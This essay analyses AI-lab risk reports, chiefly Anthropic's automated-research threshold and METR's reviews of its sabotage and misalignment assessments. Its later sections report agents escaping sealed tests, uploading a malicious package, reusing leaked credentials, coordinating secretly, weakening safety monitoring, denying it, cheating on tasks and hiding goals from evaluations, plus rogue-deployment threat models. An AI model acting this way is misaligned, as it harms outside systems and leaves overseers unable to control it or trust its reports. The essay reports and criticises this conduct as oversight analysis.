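A model that can do AI research can help build its successor, which may do the research even faster. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best guess was that automated research, in AI and in fields such as robotics and cyberwarfare, was the threat most likely to transform the world. An authoritarian government that got such models first might gain a lasting military lead. If the models had dangerous goals of their own, people might lose control of them.

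Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers think AI's growing role in research shows that full automation is coming, while others see that role as a mundane extension of existing tools.

Anthropic has changed its description of the danger point at least twice.

| Period | What would count |
|---|---|
| Before version 3.0 of the policy | A model that could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher |
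| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields |
| July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |

Testers can give a model a junior researcher's tasks and see how it does, but no test of a single model can measure how fast a company's models are improving. The July threshold therefore depends on how Anthropic interprets a trend.

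The timing of the first change looks convenient, because by February Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks, which brought it close to the old threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to modify a threshold or find a way around it whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but objects to the July wording only because it is harder to parse. Anthropic also disclosed the change in a section of its August *Risk Report* (2026). And the July wording is harder for Anthropic to avoid than a threshold of full automation would be, because a doubling of the pace counts even if people still direct all the research.

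### The evidence in February

Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, on average. It scored at or near the maximum on most of an internal set of machine-learning tasks. On another internal set, modelled on Anthropic researchers' own projects, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to treat any score below 0.6 as showing that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tasks had chosen that threshold by judgement. Anthropic would presumably have counted a score of 0.58 as evidence that the model couldn't do the job, so 0.613 should have made the company at least slightly more worried, even though it doesn't show that the model could.

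In a November 2025 thread quoted by the forum user wunan, METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk warned that models were nearing the top scores on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. He added that the company had given very little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year. The remaining evidence was the survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, its grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months if the company improved the software and tools around it. Anthropic wrote in the risk report that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked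 the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

Anthropic reasoned that a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff either. This inference is sound, but it doesn't address the second half of the company's own wording, which covers dramatic acceleration. METR pointed out that if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the research direction.

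### How the survey was worded

Anthropic shared the survey's questions with METR, which described them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the idea absurd had to give the same answer as someone who thought it nearly as likely as not.

The staff survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 was the safety level at issue), and its first line described it as one of the main inputs on ruling that level "out or in". METR did not object to stating the purpose, but thought the title and first line could still nudge people towards answers that ruled the level out. The table containing the most important question was labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could have a similar effect.

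Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic sent them direct messages and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It singled out these five because their answers implied higher risk, so this was the one-sided rechecking described earlier. METR saw no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it had read only summaries of them.

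One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them as not believing the model met the threshold. METR thought it more accurate to report one missing answer and 15 answers below 50%. Anthropic had also asked staff to assume only "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but left that word out of the risk report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

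### What 16 answers of "under 50%" can show

All 16 people would tick "unlikely" whether they put the chance at 40% or at 1%, so readers can't tell from the unanimous result which of the two they believed.

Having 16 respondents doesn't solve this, because the average of 16 guesses of 40% is still 40%. Their combined judgement could justify more confidence than any one of them had if each had separate evidence, but they were colleagues judging the same model, probably from similar experience.

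Taken at face value, the survey suggests that fewer than about one in six of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model more likely than not to become a replacement. If 17% had thought so, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them only about 5% of the time (0.83<sup>16</sup>). But Anthropic chose a mix of roles rather than a random sample, and the calculation uses the answers people gave after the follow-ups. Before the follow-ups, five of the 16 answers (31%) were something other than "unlikely".

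METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people write any percentage. Either change would have cost almost nothing.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6's limited capabilities as its reason for rating the risk "very low", and that reason needed stronger evidence than "less likely than not". It could have argued instead that even a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would not mean a 40% chance of catastrophe, because much more would have to happen first.

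Another part of the survey supports Anthropic better. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. The median was 100%, so the typical respondent felt twice as productive. A simple model by Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), helps to translate this into a pace of progress. Cotra explains that AI improves both because researchers find better methods and because companies use more computing power. For research alone to double the pace of overall progress, methods might have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up in methods.

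The calculation also works in reverse. If every researcher's output doubled, methods would improve about 1.4 times (√2) as fast, and overall progress would be only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as before.

The true figure may have been lower still, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as an earlier METR trial with software developers had found. This was one reason METR distrusted the survey, and it means that not every flaw in the survey made the models look safer. Anthropic's staff later gave even higher estimates for a stronger model, Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded that the company's AI was very unlikely to be speeding up its employees' work fourfold.

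### METR accepts the conclusion but not the case for it

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It explained in the summary of its original review that it agreed because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field.

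Anthropic wrote the risk report before those months of public use, so the company could not have relied on them. It did have other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, that it left out of the report, and METR found this evidence meaningful when Anthropic shared it. Anthropic's staff may therefore have had better reasons for their belief than the ones they published, though readers of the report could not have known this.

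METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so METR dropped both complaints from its updated review. METR had learned of the missing answer only because Anthropic disclosed it.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In a June blog post reported by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Kwa (2026) calculated from that figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagreed. In Cotra's model, slightly more than doubling researchers' output would still leave overall progress far below twice its old rate.

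Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

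Anthropic also disclosed some less reassuring findings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company disclosed signs of acceleration and raised its estimate of a separate risk, that of misaligned models, from "very low" to "low".

METR published two reports on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called the early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and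 October 2025.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa both describe how much the answer depends on the method.

| Measure | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator, from figures in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
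| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the figure isn't absurd under Cotra's model, in which sustaining a doubled pace might require roughly a tenfold gain in labour.

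Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Cotra reported that in the first week of November, the company wrote in its S-1, the registration document for the sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

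### Which explanation fits

Rapid progress explains part of the gap between August and November. METR's estimate is for October, and it included unreleased models that made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-off jump. But Anthropic already had the figures behind the 1.97 in August, so later progress can't explain why the company chose "not yet" over "roughly two".

The limits of the available tests explain more of Anthropic's decision. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR (2026) still described the results as consistent with progress roughly on trend. For its September assessment of a later model, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

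*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the November result surprised many outsiders. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These outsiders didn't need Anthropic's models to be below a threshold, so although they had seen less of the company's data, their surprise shows that someone without Anthropic's interests could easily have made the same mistake.

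Honest analysts could also have called Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 a small step or a large one, depending on which of the company's own measures they trusted. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, which Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

The threshold makes the problem worse, because a ratio of about two can fall on either side of it. METR compared the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose the models gained 10 points a year on average in METR's period, 12 in their fastest sustained stretch, and 19 now. The current pace is 1.9 times the earlier one by METR's comparison, but about 1.6 times by the policy's. It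 could also matter how much of the increase has to come from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. Cotra read METR's report and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but another careful reader could disagree.

The July wording is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic meets the threshold if it *expects* a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one. On 10 November it cited such an expectation. In August its central estimate was already just below two and AI was speeding up its research, so it is fair to ask why it didn't expect a doubling then. Anthropic could answer that it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which is a real reason but was also convenient for the company.

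Motivated reasoning seems most likely to have played a part here. In both reports, Anthropic had an uncertain measurement and gave the public the more reassuring version of it. When METR reviewed the February report, it objected to the lowest answer option, the framing, the follow-ups, the missing answer and the dropped word, all of which would tend to make the risk look lower. That pattern may reflect motivated reasoning, but METR was checking whether Anthropic had justified a low rating, so it was more likely to notice errors in that direction.

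Anthropic may still have wanted to play down acceleration in its formal assessments, even though it advertised it in the June blog post. Announcing that AI writes most of the code has little downside for the company and may impress investors, whereas formally finding that it has crossed the threshold brings extra obligations, including outside review in some cases. Those obligations are much lighter than the pause required under the original policy, so the pressure that Karnofsky described should have eased by August. The S-1 created pressure in the other direction, because American companies can be sued if they mislead investors about a known risk. That may help to explain why Anthropic's clearest statement about the threshold appeared there.

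Anthropic supplied most of the evidence for METR's criticism, including the survey questions, the summaries of the follow-ups and the private August report, and let METR publish that criticism. A company knowingly misrepresenting its models would have been unlikely to do that, so deliberate deception is the least plausible explanation. Openness is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because people who sincerely believe a convenient conclusion have no reason to hide how they reached it. The public also had less information than METR. If Anthropic had published its central estimate and the range around it in August, and not just which side of two it favoured, readers could have seen nearly three months earlier how close the company was to its own threshold.

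## Do outside reviewers agree with labs about the risk from misaligned models?

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals, but they have been much less willing to agree that the company had shown this. METR likewise accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February argument about automated research but found the support for it inadequate.

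In two of its reviews, METR separately recorded whether it agreed with each of Anthropic's main claims, whether the reasoning behind the claim was good enough, and whether Anthropic had given enough information.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first full assessment of this risk as practice, before its policy required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or skewing a government's decisions.

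Their conclusion relied on three general claims about Opus 4. It was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

Two teams reviewed the report, one from Anthropic and one from METR. According to Bowman and colleagues, both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

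In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR objected most to how Anthropic used its second claim. Anthropic's evidence for the claim was about complex tasks, but Anthropic also relied on the claim to argue that Opus 4 had not distorted its own test results. Recognising a test may be a simple task, and the evidence did not cover simple tasks. METR therefore thought Anthropic was overconfident in its tests of the model's goals. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

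An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of those 12 issues were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 no longer appeared. Anthropic may have improved its argument, or METR may have softened its criticism. METR reported that Anthropic had addressed many of its points and that Anthropic's check before publication changed none of METR's conclusions, which supports the first explanation.

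METR's questions led Anthropic to make an important correction. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as OpenAI had done for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Some concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

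People at Anthropic found and reported this error after METR's question gave them a reason to check an answer that suited their argument. The problem came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Mowshowitz headed one of the disclosures "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, because parts of its argument depended on not having seen any.

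### Claude Opus 4.6

Four months later METR reviewed a similar report on a more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the overall rating but was more critical of the argument.

| METR's verdicts | Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk is very low | Agreed | Agreed |
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
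| Agreed, mostly agreed, uncertain | 14, 2, 0 | 9, 5, 1 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Claims with a significant gap in the information | 3 | 0 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the later report, because METR's 2025 verdicts apply to a revised draft and its 2026 verdicts to the draft it first received. Revision reduced the number of significant issues from six to three in 2025 and from eight to six in 2026. The later argument looks weaker whether the issues are counted before or after revision, although Anthropic had become better at supplying information.

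METR agreed that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour, had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. If the assessment would often miss hidden goals, finding none is weak evidence of safety.

METR doubted the assessment partly because Anthropic's tests had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it warned that its set-up and its checks for cheating had differed between the two. Cheating on a software task is much less serious than planning a catastrophe, but an assessment that missed one kind of misbehaviour may have missed others, some of them worse.

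METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had given very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself and had relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic told METR privately that one worrying experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. A reader looking for reassurance could easily have made only the first adjustment.

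METR dropped or downgraded some of its objections because of information that Anthropic had sent it privately and left out of the original report. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. METR downgraded an objection about this scan from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more about the results. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those.

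METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) also reported. The company had little to gain from a higher rating, so the change deserves more weight than another "very low" would have. But Anthropic said the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

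Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims, each with its own degree of confidence. It thought a model was "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere and had gone unnoticed. It gave four supporting arguments, two of which made such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

Four arguments provide less assurance if they are not independent, as with DeepMind's near-identical tests. Any that assume the model can't hide what it is doing would all fail if it could. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

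In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's "low" risk rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

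Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their agreement is therefore a second opinion on Anthropic's evidence but doesn't confirm that the evidence was accurate or complete.

Over the year, METR became less confident in the argument but barely changed its verdict on the risk. In October 2025 it considered the evidence "rigorous enough in total" to support the conclusion. A year later it was relying mostly on the models' limited abilities, the part of the argument most likely to stop holding as the models improve. In June, METR had already failed to find an upper limit to Claude Mythos 5's abilities on its hardest software tasks. Once a model is capable enough, Anthropic will need to show that its training or its safeguards work, and METR found Anthropic's case for both weak.

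Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Outside reviewers of a misalignment report therefore have to judge its argument without an established test.

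### The incidents that Anthropic missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

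The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had used AI agents to search quickly because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found another set of tests with internet access. The set included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

The incident happened before Anthropic published its February risk reports and before METR reviewed the one on Opus 4.6, but METR didn't know about it when judging the model. It happened in a test, without the safeguards on public models, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about weeks of safe public use, but it was clearly relevant to how the model behaves. How many incidents are known depends on how hard people have looked, which is why METR advised Anthropic in 2025 to look harder. Anthropic has since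 scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because someone had misconfigured the tests and Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It told Congress much the same in a letter that it later walked back, according to a critic's list of complaints in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). By 31 August the company also blamed two alignment issues, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

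In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. To test whether the model had really taken the situation for a simulation, Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

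Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This resembles the experiments Kunda described, in which people with different goals judge the same evidence. It is a better test for motivated reasoning than anyone can run on a company, because nobody can compare Anthropic's judgments with those of an otherwise identical company that has no stake in its models.

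Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written, and it attributes the mistake to a hurried preliminary analysis. Haste is a plausible cause, since the model had repeated the simulation story throughout the transcript and a disinterested reader might have accepted it too. But Anthropic already had evidence that models leave some of their thinking out of their written reasoning, and the simulation story made its models look better, so motivated reasoning may have contributed. Anthropic then tested the story, withdrew it and published the Mythos 5 transcript, so any bias did not prevent it from correcting the mistake.

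The incidents also support METR's doubts about the alignment assessments. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It maintains that the models were pursuing their assigned tasks and never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

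The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found a further case. In its tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfiguration could not explain the actions. It published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), eleven weeks later.

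### OpenAI and the other labs

Early in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider assessment by METR. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

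METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

OpenAI's incident in July partly supported that concern. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started these agents for an evaluation, so they were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but hundreds had acted together without permission. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

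OpenAI's published ratings had not covered this kind of behaviour. Its High rating for GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity, for example, meant that the model could help break into a real system. The rating didn't measure how often the model would do so uninvited, so the later incidents do not contradict it.

OpenAI's later disclosures concerned that missing question. Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and according to Information Age, the Australian government did not learn of it until September. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of those agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying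 explanation.

In early July, OpenAI's public record therefore lacked most of the relevant evidence about its agents. OpenAI may have been concealing the cases, or it may not yet have found them or finished investigating them. Anthropic did not notice its fourth incident for seven months, although it had the transcript in its files.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because few people were better placed to know what the company left out of its reports. But a broken culture could lead to false reports or to accurate ones that are ignored, and his remark doesn't identify a published claim that was wrong. People who leave a company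 in protest also have their own reasons to describe it harshly.

### Why the most open lab can look the worst

Outside reviewers can only criticize what they can see, so a lab that publishes more gives them more to criticize. Suppose one lab has 10 serious incidents in a year and publishes eight of them, while another has 40 and publishes four. The first lab appears twice as dangerous, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

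The same selection problem affects written arguments. A lab that publishes a paragraph saying its model seems safe will draw fewer objections than one that publishes a detailed argument, even if the paragraph gives weak reasons. METR could list eight significant problems in Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had written it down and answered more than two dozen questions about it. Bowman and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had prepared a complete case about misalignment like their pilot report, although Google DeepMind had published a narrower safety case on scheming five months earlier.

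Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, and The Next Web took its headline from that disclosure. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The failure was serious and the coverage was fair, but readers can't tell from the headline whether other labs also left their contractors' requests unfiltered.

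Openness shouldn't excuse a bad argument either. A lab still chooses which failures to describe and how, and frank admissions in one chapter can make readers trust the next one too much. Anthropic was open about its three incidents in July but explained them wrongly.

A fairer comparison would ask every lab the same questions and count how often each one's claims fail, including claims it would have preferred not to make. The Frontier Risk Report came closest, since four companies answered similar questions about the same month. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also let companies withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, so readers can't tell whether any did.

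## Do labs' arguments for building frontier AI consider the alternatives fairly?

Labs write risk reports about models they have already built. Whether to build such models at all is a separate question, which they usually answer in essays, policies and short sections near the end of longer documents.

### The argument in steps

The usual argument for a careful developer at the frontier, meaning among the companies with the most capable models, has three premises:

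1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be.
3. A company can stay at the frontier only by building and selling very capable models.

Labs conclude that a careful company should build and sell frontier models. This doesn't follow from their premises alone, because a company at the frontier also does harm, for example by giving its rivals a reason to hurry. The argument works only if the good the company does outweighs that harm.

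In a recent version of the argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive hopes for a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices (Amodei, 2026). When recruits join because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

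Evidence that companies or governments can slow AI development together would count against the premise that somebody will build frontier AI anyway. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Mowshowitz remarked that America had not lost to China as a result. These short interruptions do not show that a pause of several years would hold, but they make it harder to treat a pause as impossible without further argument.

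Labs that act on the premise also help make it true. If three labs each keep building because the other two will, each is right about the others and gives them a reason to continue. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies described this pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

The best evidence that a careful developer helps is that at least twelve developers now publish safety policies, which Anthropic says it was the first to do. The case would be weaker if those companies would have written policies anyway, or if competition made the careful developer behave more like its rivals. Anthropic has already dropped its original promise to pause. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier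 company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck.

**Does helping require frontier models?** In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that a company learns how to make safeguards cheap and practical by using them in a competitive business, and that otherwise it "would simply be theorizing". This argument is plausible for safeguards, but less so for advising governments or finding flaws in models, which METR and the UK's AI Security Institute do without building frontier models. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. The size of that difference is very important, because a company slightly behind the frontier would probably do less to speed up its rivals.

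### How Anthropic weighs its own existence

Anthropic addressed these questions near the end of its February report. It claimed three kinds of benefit from being a frontier company:

- **Useful applications.** It gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, for example, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.
- **Safety practices that others can copy.** These include methods for training and auditing models, and defences against the theft of a model.
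- **Information.** Anthropic publishes what it learns about its models' dangerous abilities and advises governments, and it thinks its experience makes it more credible.

Anthropic said it was counting only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right comparison. Some of its examples don't clearly meet that standard, because scientists might have used another company's model with similar tools instead. The same problem affects Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which mentions that the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write its Ebola situation report in under an hour, instead of up to a day. This is a benefit of AI, but Anthropic can count it as its own contribution only if a rival's model would have done the job worse or later.

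In the February report, Anthropic also acknowledged that it may speed up other developers, which can train on its models' outputs, copy its ideas or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. Those developers might lack comparable safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic listed three ways faster progress could increase risk, such as leaving less time for research and regulation, and three ways it could reduce risk, such as preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It concluded that the overall effect "isn't obvious".

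That is a fair account of the uncertainty, but it had little influence on the verdict. A hypothetical example shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without a certain company. The company's safety work lowers the chance by 1 percentage point, and its own models add 0.1. If it also adds 0.2 points by speeding up its rivals, the total is 9.3% and the company makes the world safer. If it adds 2 points that way, the total is 11.1% and the company makes the world less safe. The direct risk from its own models hardly matters in either case. Anthropic devoted more than 70 pages to direct risks and little more than one to acceleration.

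Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". In the body of the report, it qualified this by calling acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". The executive summary repeats the conclusion without the caveat, so anyone who read only the summary would not learn that a potentially decisive harm was still unknown.

Anthropic based the verdict on its finding that direct risks were low, so a finding that they were high could in principle have changed it. But Anthropic did not say how much acceleration would have changed the verdict, or what benefit the company had to deliver. It wrote that it did not want to preserve its position "at all costs" and that there were many other ways to do good, but it did not compare any of them with staying at the frontier. It could have considered a company that stays six months behind the leaders, or one that tests other developers'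 models and sells none.

Anthropic's August report listed different benefits, including its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and its support for state safety laws. By then Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models by one step, but it reached the same conclusion about its own existence. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. A small increase in risk would not necessarily change the conclusion, so the lack of change is not suspicious by itself. Mowshowitz responded to the conclusion with "They would think that", but said he could see both sides of the argument.

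### The risk one company adds

For each threat, Anthropic assesses both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its models add to the risk from other developers' models. Absolute risk is the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

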